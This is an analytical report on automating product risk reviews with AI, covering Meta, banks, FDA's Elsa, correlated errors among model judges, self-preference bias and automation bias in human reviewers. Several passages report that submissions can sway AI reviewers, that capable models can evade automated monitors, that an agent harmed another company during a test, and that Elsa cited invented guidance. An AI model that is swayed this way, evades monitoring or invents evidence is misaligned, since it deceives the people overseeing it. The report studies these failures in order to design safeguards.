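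The argument that automation gives experts more time for risky cases could still hold after the cuts, depending on how many reviewers Meta kept. As a hypothetical example, if Meta went from 300 reviewers for 20,000 cases to 200 for the 2,000 that software can't handle, the expert time available per case would rise from about 25 hours to 170. If it kept only 20 reviewers, the time would fall to 17 hours. Meta declined to tell Bloomberg Government how many people it had laid off or how many still worked on privacy compliance, so outsiders can't tell whether the time per case rose or fell.

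### Campaigners and the UK regulator

Within weeks of NPR's report, British campaigners raised the matter with Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to produce "suitable and sufficient" assessments of the risks from illegal content and the risks to children. In a letter of 6 June, *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act* (2025), the online safety charity Molly Rose Foundation and others asked Ofcom to declare that assessments produced wholly or mainly by automation would not normally meet that standard. The other signatories included the children's charity NSPCC, the Internet Watch Foundation and Arturo Béjar, a former Meta manager.

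The letter goes somewhat beyond the evidence. NPR had reported that Meta would automate "up to" 90 per cent of assessments and was considering automating those in sensitive areas, but the letter presents both as settled plans. It also groups the internal reviews of individual product changes that NPR described with the assessments of a whole service that the Act requires. A platform that reviews its changes badly will know less about its overall risks, but Meta could automate those reviews and still have people write the assessments of the whole service.

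Meta said the letter deliberately misstated its approach. A spokesperson told the Guardian that Meta's experts had built a tool that "helps teams identify when legal and policy requirements apply". Ofcom replied that it was considering the concerns and that companies should tell it who completed, reviewed and approved their assessments (The Guardian, *UK campaigners raise alarm over report of Meta plan to use AI*, 2025). Figueiredo (2025) reports in *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions* that those staff must sign the assessments. A signature identifies someone to hold responsible but doesn't show how much of the assessment that person checked.

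The campaigners wrote again in September, after Meta acknowledged that its guidelines for AI chatbots were a mistake. The Molly Rose Foundation (2025) noted that the guidelines appeared to have stayed in force for several weeks after 24 July, when Meta's assessments under the Act were due. This suggests a failure in Meta's governance, but the letter does not link it to automated review.

By December the Molly Rose Foundation was criticising the whole industry. Its *The Online Safety Act* (2025) cites an Ofcom analysis that found "notable issues" with many of the first risk assessments. No social media platform had rated itself high-risk for content about suicide, self-harm and depression. If the charity is right that platforms play down their risks, the problem extends well beyond Meta's software, and an AI reviewer trained on such assessments would learn to rate risks too low.

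Outsiders have little chance to check Meta's assessments. When someone requested information from Meta's children's risk assessments about safety features on WhatsApp, Ofcom confirmed that it held relevant information but refused to release it (Ofcom, *Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

On 26 August 2026 a federal judge approved a settlement between Meta and 29 US states over alleged harms to children and teenagers. Meta did not admit wrongdoing. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* explains that an independent auditor will evaluate the youth-safety measures Meta agreed to, including time limits and tools for parents, and publish summaries. The auditor could reveal whether those measures work, but it won't necessarily examine the risk reviews Meta does before launching other products.

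### The figures that are missing

Meta has published how many reviews it does and how much it has spent on its privacy programme, which was more than $8 billion by June 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* (2025). It has not disclosed the share of high-risk projects that the software rates too low, the number of automated decisions it audits, or what the audits find.

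If Meta automates 90 per cent of 20,000 reviews a year, the software closes 18,000 cases. Even if Meta audited 300 of these at random and found no errors, there could still be up to 180 mistakes a year. To lower that limit to 18, Meta would have to audit about 3,000 cases, or one in six, and again find no errors.

Meta does compare its models with people in content moderation, where software decides whether a post breaks the rules. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports Meta's claim that its language models make 13 per cent fewer errors than human moderators and catch 10 per cent more real violations. These figures are relative, so if human moderators were wrong about 10 per cent of posts, the models would be wrong about 8.7 per cent. One insider objected that the models remove harmless content and that the rollout has too little oversight.

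Meta also plans to automate more than 90 per cent of moderation for some types of content by the end of 2026. This is separate from the 90 per cent in NPR's report, which concerns reviews of product changes. The accuracy of moderation is much easier to measure, because several people can judge the same post within minutes and compare their answers with the software's. Harm from a product change may appear months later or never, and the company rarely learns what would have happened if an expert had reviewed the change. Meta could still have experts review a random sample of product changes without seeing the software's answers, and publish how often the two disagreed.

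Meta could also publish what its reviews concluded about products that later went wrong. Thieves took over about 20,000 Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to send verification codes to a different email address, according to Social Media Today's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). Meta says it has fixed the fault. The public doesn't know whether people or software reviewed the bot, or whether anyone considered what the bot could do for a user who lied.

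### Banks, IBM and software vendors

In most of the public examples from banks, AI only makes recommendations. At one large bank, for example, an AI agent proposes fraud detection rules and analysts review every one. A human expert also directed each step of the Discover experiment, which does not show how Discover validates the models it relies on.

Banks also have a reason to go more slowly than Meta, because the Financial Stability Board wants testers kept separate from developers. A bank that copied the process NPR described would need an independent person or tool to verify at least some of the product team's confirmations before launch.

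IBM's researchers envision delegating more to their open-source intake software, with human sign-off "only when necessary". The software's release does not show that IBM relies on it for its own reviews.

Privacy software vendors say their products work at the drafting and recommending stages. DataGrail's tool identifies the most important risks and writes a privacy impact assessment for a person to approve. Transcend, which has several clients under consent decrees, configures its tools to follow each client's internal guidelines. Its chief executive, Ben Brook, told Bloomberg Government that a well-built AI system can match or outperform people in privacy reviews, and DataGrail's co-founder, Daniel Barber, said that AI lets staff do ten times the work. Both men sell these tools, and neither provided data to support his claim.

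Keith Enright, a former chief privacy officer at Google, has less to gain from any one product. He told the same outlet that privacy teams' resources had not come close to keeping up with the volume and speed of business demands, and that people in the field had long expected technology to close the gap. He also warned that companies need controls for the risks the tools create, such as invented information.

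### AI developers' own oversight

Companies that build the most capable models use AI to oversee some of their own work. OpenAI uses automated monitoring for its AI agents. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its AI research is automated, for an estimate it published in September 2026. Success at these tasks would not show that an AI reviewer can safely close low-risk cases, even though both tasks have higher stakes than reviewing a meeting summariser.

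An agent can take far more steps than a person could read, so an automated monitor usually adds a check where there would otherwise be none. Even a monitor that catches only half of the dangerous actions leaves the company better off, unless the company gives its agents more freedom because it trusts the monitor. Automatic approval, however, removes a check that a person used to make, so a tool that caught only half of the high-risk cases would leave a company worse off than careful human review would.

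The cost of a mistake also differs. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that an agent can harm another company during what was meant to be a test. If such an incident costs $100 million, an expert's review costs $2,000 and experts catch 80 per cent of problems, the company should let software close a case alone only if the chance of an incident is below 1 in 40,000. No published test of an AI reviewer has shown close to that level of reliability. For most meeting summarisers, the potential loss is small enough that a much less accurate AI reviewer would be adequate.

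Anthropic's ratings are used for an overall estimate, not for approvals, so a rating that is too high may offset one that is too low. The estimate could still be wrong if the models consistently overrate their own contribution, and people would have to rate a random sample of the work themselves to check. Mistakes in a risk review don't offset each other. If a CV tool is put in too low a risk tier and turns applicants away, sending a harmless summariser to an expert does not help those applicants.

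| Organisation | Task | Who decides | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Product risk review | Product teams in most cases, according to NPR; experts double-check, according to Protti | Number of reviews and spending; no error rates |
| Meta | Content moderation | Language models for about half of the work, with plans for more than 90% of some types | Meta's own comparison with human moderators, reported by The Decoder |
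| Large bank in the Financial Stability Board's case studies | New fraud detection rules | Fraud analysts review every rule | Description of the process |
| Discover | Validation of experimental models | A human expert directs each step | Test results on three public datasets; no comparison with human validators |
| IBM | Software for compliance questionnaires and lists of risks | People, "only when necessary" | No figures on how often it picks the right risks |
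| DataGrail | Privacy impact assessments | The customer's staff approve each one | Vendor's claims, reported by Bloomberg Government |
| Anthropic | Rating how much of its AI research is automated | No case to approve; the ratings feed into an estimate | An estimate based on its own models' ratings |

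## How AI reviewers go wrong

Meta, banks and vendors have not published error rates for their AI reviewers, so most of the evidence on how such tools fail comes from related cases. These include language models that grade answers or rank CVs, a chatbot at the US drug regulator and a company that automates security paperwork.

### When two tools miss the same case

One safeguard is to have a second AI reviewer check the first. Suppose tools A and B each miss 10 per cent of high-risk cases, and the company closes a case only if both clear it. If their errors are independent, 1 per cent of high-risk cases (10 per cent of 10 per cent) get past both tools. If B misses half of the cases that A misses, 5 per cent get past both. The table applies these rates to the 50 high-risk cases in the earlier portfolio of 1,000.

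| Share of A's misses that B also misses | High-risk cases both miss | Expected number out of 50 | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 25% | 2.5% | 1.25 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 9% | 4.5 | 0.89 |

Error consistency measures how far two tools' errors overlap beyond chance. The formula is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

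where the tools agree on a case if both are right or both are wrong. If B misses half of what A misses, both are right on 85 per cent of the high-risk cases and wrong on 5 per cent, so observed agreement is 0.90. Independent tools would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The result is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44.

The overlap between two reviewers' misses can determine whether automatic approval saves money. If a missed case costs $2 million, the company in the example needs a catch rate slightly above 98 per cent. Two reviewers that miss cases independently would reach 99 per cent, but two that share half their misses would reach only 95 per cent.

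When two language models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions on a Stanford leaderboard, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent by chance. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to nearly every question that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

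Buying the tools from different companies reduces shared errors only a little. With other factors held constant, two models from the same developer agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 points more often on the Stanford leaderboard. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so a company that picks the two best models may get two that make the same mistakes.

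These percentages can't go straight into the table. A tool that decides whether a case is high-risk can give only one wrong answer per case, so two tools that are both wrong always agree. The company needs to know how often they are wrong on the same case. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring this. It extends error consistency to account for which wrong answer a model gives and how confident it is. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The overlap was greater among the more capable models. Harder questions explained little of this, and the researchers don't know the main cause.

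Both studies mostly used multiple-choice questions and models that are now well out of date. If the trend has continued, current models overlap even more, but a company should measure the overlap on its own past cases.

A better second check would use different information. For example, a script that reads the CV-ranking tool's account permissions would also miss some problems, but not the same ones that two models reading the same form would both miss.

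### Favouring its own work

Some language models overrate their own writing, a tendency known as self-preference. This can be a problem when a product team writes its documentation with the same model that the AI reviewer runs on. *UDA* (2025) recounts that researchers reported self-preference in 2023 and that later work linked it to models' ability to recognise their own text.

Models' bias towards their own answers varies widely. On a set of difficult user questions called Arena Hard, *UDA* found that models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38 per cent lower to 90 per cent higher than other models' ratings of the same answers. Large models tended to favour their own answers when the writers' names were hidden, and less so when the real names were shown. Small models became more biased when the names were shown. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026)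 likewise finds that labels identifying who wrote a text can bias a model's judgement in either direction. Removing the author's name from a file is therefore not a reliable remedy.

A model might also prefer its own answers because they are better. Goel and colleagues controlled for this with 8,707 questions that had known answers. Nine models judged, without an answer key, whether written answers from 39 models were correct. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent, so the judge overrated both and ranked them in the wrong order.

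The judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, whether or not they came from the same family. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. It remained between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. This doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores, but it could, because a judge that makes the same mistake as another model will mark that model's wrong answer correct.

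The same process can make a judge too harsh. Kim and colleagues found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as incorrect. An AI reviewer that misunderstands a legal exemption might therefore reject one team's correct analysis and pass another's file that contains the same misunderstanding.

Neither study tested risk documentation. A company could cheaply test for the bias there by having the reviewer's own model, a different model and a person each write up the facts of the same 20 past deployments. If the reviewer's ratings change with the writer, the company has measured the bias on the kind of file it handles. Writing style may be part of the cause, since *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to reduce self-preference by changing the style of responses and the data used in a model's later training. A form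 with short factual fields would leave less room for style than a long report.

### Evidence that doesn't exist

An AI reviewer can also cite a document that doesn't exist to support its conclusion. The best-known recent example comes from drug regulation. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave all its staff access to Elsa, a chatbot built on Anthropic's Claude model. That month two of the agency's leaders proposed having AI make a first pass over application documents, which can exceed 500,000 pages, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA aims for 'rapid or instant' drug reviews*.

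Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* reports that CNN spoke to six current and former FDA employees about Elsa, the agency's AI tool. Three said it was helpful for tasks such as meeting notes, while three said it made up studies. In NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, a reviewer said Elsa had cited FDA guidance that did not exist, convincingly enough that colleagues searched the agency's network for it.

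The health department, which oversees the FDA, rejected CNN's report. According to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025), a spokesperson said CNN had taken information out of context and led with "disgruntled former employees" and people who had never used the current version. But the department told NOTUS that language models "inherently hallucinate" and that the FDA had therefore added guardrails, disclaimers and training. FDA commissioner Marty Makary told CNN that he hadn't heard the specific concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary.

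These accounts show that staff encountered the problem, but not how often. About 6,000 employees used Elsa each week in June 2025, according to RAPS's *FDA* (2025), and a handful of anonymous complaints isn't enough to calculate an error rate. The agency's replies didn't include one.

Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, told a conference that June that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when working on documents because it has to cite them. He later clarified that this applied only when staff used it with a document library, and that otherwise it could invent things, as any language model can. Forced citations are a good defence against invented studies, but the tool can still misdescribe a real one, a problem CNN's sources also reported. For example, an AI reviewer could cite a genuine test report as evidence that the CV tool is fair to older applicants when the report only compares men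 and women. Software can check that the report exists, but somebody has to read it to see whether it supports the claim.

Checking an AI reviewer's work can use up the time the tool saves. Futurism reports that one FDA employee complained of wasting "a lot of extra time" on heightened vigilance. If an AI's first pass saves an expert two hours but contains 40 citations that each take three minutes to check, checking them uses up the full two hours.

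In May 2026 the FDA announced an expanded version of the tool, Elsa 4.0, which can generate documents and run custom agents. It said that human experts verify all the tool's inputs, analysis and use of outputs (FDA (2026)). Officials also claimed 98 per cent accuracy for AI-assisted redaction of documents requested by the public, according to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026). That figure doesn't distinguish errors that black out harmless words from errors that leave trade secrets visible.

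### The dispute over Delve

A compliance file can contain false evidence even when no model has made a mistake. In *Delve*, published in March 2026, the anonymous writer deepdelver (2026) accused the compliance startup Delve of producing fake evidence and writing conclusions that audit firms merely signed. Delve helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, which assess a company's controls over security, availability and privacy. Customers rely on these reports to choose suppliers, so a false one misleads people who have never dealt with Delve.

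Delve denies this. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, it says that it does not issue compliance reports and that licensed auditors independently test each customer's controls and write the final opinion. It also denies supplying pre-filled evidence and describes the material as standard templates, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). According to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by the Mexican university UDLAP, by April the company was removing substandard audit firms from its network and offering free re-audits, and its chief executive, Kaushik, admitted that it "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. His admission supports the complaints about quality but not the accusation of fabrication.

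Even by Delve's own account, customers edit a draft report before the auditors test the controls. This saves time, but it also gives everyone a conclusion to work towards. In model governance, a company could require the AI reviewer to leave every finding blank until the test result is in the file. The company should also be suspicious of uniformly good results. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises companies that "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations should prompt scrutiny. If 30 product teams submit nearly identical risk assessments and none reports a problem, an expert should ask several of them for the raw test data.

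### Submissions that sway the tool

The wording of a submission can sometimes sway the AI reviewer towards approval without any change to the deployment. This can happen because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it judges as text. A company can reduce the risk by keeping the two clearly separate, screening files with ordinary software before the model reads them, and limiting the tool to a few fixed outputs. Testers should try to sway the tool before its release and after each change. Suspected attempts in real submissions should go to a person.

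None of these defences is complete, so approval should depend as far as possible on evidence that the product team doesn't write, such as permissions taken directly from the bank's systems. Researchers have found that capable models can sometimes evade automated monitors, so a monitor that raises no alarm doesn't prove an AI agent behaved as intended.

### Different answers to the same case

An AI reviewer may judge the same deployment differently depending on how it is described. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* summarises research in which models' judgements depended on the order of the answers, their length and their emotional tone. Those experiments were about grading answers, but a risk tier shouldn't depend on tone either. Repeated runs can also produce different results, as the GAF-Guard test showed.

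Even slight inconsistency in the tool's answers helps a team that resubmits its form. Suppose the tool wrongly clears a particular high-risk case one time in ten, and each attempt is independent. A team that tries up to five times has a 41 per cent chance of getting a clearance. The company can counter this by running the tool on several rewordings of every submission and escalating the case if any run rates it high-risk. This catches random errors but not misunderstandings that the model repeats in every run.

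An update to the model can change its answers without changing its overall accuracy. If the old and new versions each judge 90 per cent of 1,000 cases correctly, and their errors are independent, they will give different verdicts on about 180 cases. The new version might also catch as many high-risk cases as the old one but miss different ones. A company that had added a fixed rule to cover the old version's weakness with recruitment tools would then have a rule it no longer needs and a new weakness it doesn't know about.

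As soon as a new version of the AI reviewer arrives, the company should run it on a saved set of past cases, including every case it has found that the AI wrongly cleared. Experts should then look at each verdict that changed. This takes hours and can rule out a bad version before the full trial, in which experts again decide every case. The company also needs a contract that lets it stay on the old version until the tests are complete. Otherwise, the supplier could replace the model overnight, and the company may not notice until it sees an unusual week of approvals.

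### One mistake, many approvals

Suppose an AI reviewer treats every extension of an approved chatbot as familiar, even if the chatbot will start giving advice about loans. If 40 such requests arrive in a year, the tool clears all 40. Human reviewers who each overlook the problem one time in ten would clear about four, spread across reviewers and months.

This difference may not show in the averages. A tool with a one-in-ten chance of containing the faulty rule also clears four bad cases on average, but it will clear either none or 40. A bank that could fix four chatbots may not be able to fix 40 at once, particularly if thousands of customers have acted on the chatbots' advice.

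Repeated errors are at least easier to find. If experts audit one closed case in ten at random, they have about a 98.5 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 40, compared with 34 per cent for four scattered mistakes. After finding one, they can also search for every other case closed under the same rule, whereas finding one person's oversight does little to help them locate the rest. But this works only if there is a record of which rule and model version were used to close each case, and if the auditor recognises the problem, which the expert who wrote the faulty rule may not.

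Random audits can still be slow. On average, about ten of the chatbots would get through before an auditor saw one. A company can reduce that number by having experts check the first few cases under each new rule and after each change to the tool.

If many companies use the same tool, its errors can spread well beyond one company. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose independently at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead used a language model picked at random, about 20 per cent got none. If all 20 used the same model, 75 per cent would get none, because every employer would interview the same people.

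The simulation partly measures correct agreement about who is qualified, since 20 perfectly accurate employers would also choose the same quarter of applicants. Kim and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument that a shared model can benefit applicants on average, because about as many people get jobs and those with offers have more choice. That benefit has no obvious equivalent in risk review. If 20 banks bought the same AI reviewer and it misjudged lending chatbots, all 20 would make the same mistake, and an examiner who compared their ratings would find that they agreed.

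### Who governs the reviewer

An AI reviewer is also a deployment, so it belongs in the company's inventory and needs a risk tier. It could look harmless on an ordinary form because it reads internal documents and never deals with customers. A bank could plausibly call it an internal productivity tool, which is one of the OCC's examples of low risk. The bank would find nothing in the interagency guidance on model risk to correct that rating, because the guidance doesn't cover generative AI.

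A review tool's risk tier should depend on what the tool is allowed to decide. A tool that only fills in forms for staff to correct could be low- or medium-risk. One that closes cases should be high-risk, because its worst mistake is as harmful as the worst deployment it could wrongly clear. A lower tier may be justified if the tool closes only cases that people or fixed rules have already sorted as low-risk, but not if the tool does the sorting, since it could mistake a high-risk case for a low-risk one.

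Experts should conduct this review themselves. The tool should not approve its own submission, and the findings on shared errors are a reason not to let a similar model decide either. The chain of reviews ends with the experts. A tool that handles 1,000 cases adds one expert review to the queue, plus another whenever it changes substantially.

The tool also needs a named owner. At a bank, this could be someone in the second line of defence who doesn't answer to the product teams and whose bonus doesn't depend on how fast reviews are completed. The owner should not be the only person who tests the tool. Internal audit, or another independent team, should keep a set of test cases hidden from the people who adjust the tool, because they may otherwise tune it to those cases. That team should set the pass marks before running the tests, so that the results can't influence them.

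Agencies should assign ownership of an AI tool to a post, so that it doesn't depend on one enthusiastic executive. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Makary, Walsh and the FDA's acting chief information officer had all left the agency by July 2026. Tala Fakhouri, an AI and regulatory strategy officer, told Bilodeau that it was now unclear who led and governed the FDA's agency-wide AI work. The FDA had reported 148 per cent more AI uses in 2025 than in 2024. The acting commissioner said that AI was still a top priority, and the departures don't show that Elsa has become less accurate. But if Elsa started inventing guidance again, staff would need to know who could restrict or withdraw the tool.

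Somebody must also be able to switch the tool off without a product team's consent. In the earlier example, the tool closed 765 of 1,000 cases and experts reviewed 235. If those cases arrive over a year, switching the tool off raises the experts' load from about 4.5 cases a week to about 19. A company without people to do that work would be under pressure to leave a faulty tool running. Transcend's Ben Brook told Bloomberg Government that no AI is better than bad AI, but that is true only if the company can still carry out reviews. It could keep fixed rules for the most routine requests, postpone launches that can wait, and practise working without the tool once a year.

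Switching off a faulty AI reviewer stops new mistakes but leaves its old approvals in place. Under Narayanan and Nagaraj's rule for connected agents, everything that depends on a failed agent stops. Applying that rule to an AI reviewer would shut down hundreds of deployments, most of them harmless. It would be more proportionate to reopen the cases that the faulty version closed, starting with the deployments that could do the most harm, and to suspend a deployment immediately only if it could cause serious harm before an expert can review it.

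## The human reviewers: attention, skill and responsibility

Every safeguard described so far ends with an expert who reviews the case and can overrule the tool. Advocates of automation expect experts to do this better once the tool handles the routine work. Whether they do depends on how carefully they review a case after seeing the tool's assessment, how well they keep their skills, and how their employer uses the time saved.

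### Automation bias

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) identifies two kinds of error caused by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by signing off a medium rating for the CV-ranking tool. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A human reviewer working through the AI reviewer's list of concerns may never ask about payroll access if the list doesn't mention it.

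Good tools can make this worse, because their mistakes are rare. In the earlier 1,000-case example, five of the tool's 765 clearances were wrong. A reviewer who confirmed all 765 at 15 a day would see a wrong one about every ten working days. After correctly agreeing with the tool 150 times, most people would read the next case less closely.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. A company has some control over all three.

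### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measures each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.23).

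The losses came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, as a reviewer does when choosing a risk tier. For tasks such as writing, people and AI together did slightly better, though the gain could have been due to chance. The results also depended on whether the people or the AI were better at the task alone. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, an AI classified bird photographs correctly 73 per cent of the time and people 81 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. With fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73 per cent but people only 55, and together they scored 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to distrust the AI.

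Few of those experiments used generative AI. In October 2026 the same team published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It draws on 420 papers, almost none of them in the first analysis, and the pattern is the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most experiments didn't include a test of the AI alone.

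AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data for the update, so it is itself an example of automated review. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. Even if a check of 30 papers finds no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 10 per cent.

For risk review, the comparison with people alone supports giving experts a tool. The comparison with AI alone is harder to apply, because nobody has published how well an AI reviewer does on its own with real deployments. The two analyses also average over all cases, but a company needs to know what its experts do in the few cases where the tool is wrong.

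### When the advice is wrong

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop*, using a task much like checking a compliance file. They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports along with a greenhouse gas figure "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. They had written the figures themselves and planted several kinds of error.

| Planted error | Share of people who caught it |
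|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

The participants compared numbers well but applied rules badly, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Applying rules is a risk reviewer's most important work. A person checking an AI reviewer's draft would probably notice a wrong date on a test report but could easily miss that the test covered the wrong thing. Participants also rejected good advice. The figure suggested for one table was correct, but seeing why required knowledge of two accounting methods, and only 21 per cent accepted it.

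Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no lower. A company worried about false clearances should still care about the extra missed errors. Many approval forms also make it more work to disagree, by requiring a written explanation instead of a click. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference, although it was only 75 pence. Participants with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate.

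The participants in that experiment were online workers, and experts may do better. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay people answered questions about teaching. When they saw only an incorrect AI label, the tutors answered incorrectly 66 per cent of the time and the lay people about 76 per cent, so expertise helped only a little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. The cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9 per cent of cases and the public in 9.0 per cent. Training may explain the gap, but cadets differ from the public in other ways.

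In recruitment, *BiasLab* (2026) found that people given recommendations by a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time. Without the AI, they chose equally across groups. If a bank rates its CV tool as lower-risk because a recruiter makes the final choice, it is relying on that recruiter not to follow a biased ranking.

The evidence against automation bias comes mostly from people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the other studies used paid online workers, who gain by finishing quickly. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*,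 a randomised trial in real clinics, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had this help from those of doctors who didn't, so the doctors were apparently not copying the chatbot. The result doesn't show whether they would have caught its mistakes.

Experts with a stake in the outcome are therefore probably less prone to automation bias than most laboratory results suggest. But an expert who confirms 15 low-risk files a day, with more waiting, works in conditions closer to those of the online workers.

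### Checking a first pass and reviewing afresh

Companies tend to use "human review" for two different tasks. In the first, a reviewer checks the AI tool's first pass, starting from its conclusion and looking for reasons to reject it. In the second, the reviewer works independently from the product team's evidence and reaches a conclusion before seeing the tool's. Only the second kind of review can be expected to find what the tool left out.

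The order in which people see information matters. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of product reviews, found that the summaries swayed people most when they came first. People who had already read other customers' reviews often didn't change their opinion. *Trusting the Tool* lists measures that reduce over-reliance on AI, including asking people to decide before they see its recommendation.

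A trial with doctors complicates the advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 US doctors difficult diagnostic cases. Some saw the AI's analysis at the start, while others recorded their own answers before seeing it and then revised them. The first group scored 85 per cent and the second 82, a difference that could be due to chance, and both beat the 75 per cent that doctors scored without AI. The group that saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, however, on the final diagnosis and next steps.

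The AI alone scored 87 per cent (90 in the paper's abstract), so doctors lost little by relying on it. Relying on a tool improves results on average when the tool is better than the person. But a risk reviewer's job is to find the exceptions, and the trial didn't report separately on cases where the AI was wrong. Recording a first opinion also added little time. Doctors who did so spent 688 seconds on a case, against 631 for the others, and this difference too could be chance.

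Everett and colleagues also noticed a bias in the opposite direction, from the doctor to the AI. They had instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that the answers influenced it anyway. A company that wants two independent opinions should therefore record the expert's and the tool's verdicts before either receives the other's.

If experts reviewed every case afresh, the AI tool would save them no time. Suppose a fresh review takes two hours and checking the tool's first pass takes 15 minutes. For 1,000 cases, fresh reviews would take 2,000 hours and checks would take 250. If experts review a random tenth afresh and check the rest, the total is 425 hours, and the company learns from the fresh reviews how much the checkers are missing. High-risk cases should always get a fresh review.

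For the remaining cases, a company can improve the checking. It can require reviewers to write a short reason whether they agree or disagree with the tool. It can also plant files with known faults among the ordinary ones. Adding 20 to the 765 closed cases would raise the share of faulty files from one in 153 to about one in 31. This gives reviewers a reason to keep looking and lets the company measure how often they find the planted faults. The planted files have to look real, because reviewers who learn to recognise them will be careful only with those.

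Explanations from the tool are less certain to help. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, except where checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations, but in the 2026 update they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. A link to the exact line in the permissions file makes checking easy, unlike three fluent paragraphs on why the deployment is low-risk.

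Another option is to assign each case to either a person or AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had people judge whether statements were true with help from GPT-4o. When the AI was confident, people put in less effort, yet they gave its answer too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own knowledge. They would have been right more often if they had followed the AI. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest. Showing people the AI's assessment of these remaining cases added almost nothing. Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar had reached a similar conclusion about medical diagnosis: cases should go either to people or to AI, and rarely to people assisted by AI.

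This is the best experimental support for the proposal to let AI reviewers close cases. An August 2026 version of the fact-checking paper goes further and estimates that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best mixture of people and AI would barely beat AI alone. But fact-checking is unusually favourable to automation. The researchers counted every mistake equally, used statements with known answers and assumed that the AI's probabilities were calibrated. In risk review, one false clearance can do as much harm as a thousand unnecessary reviews, and the file may omit the fact that decides the case. Still, a person who just confirms a tool's high-confidence answers adds little in either setting, so a company should either let the tool decide those cases, if audits support doing so, or have someone review them properly.

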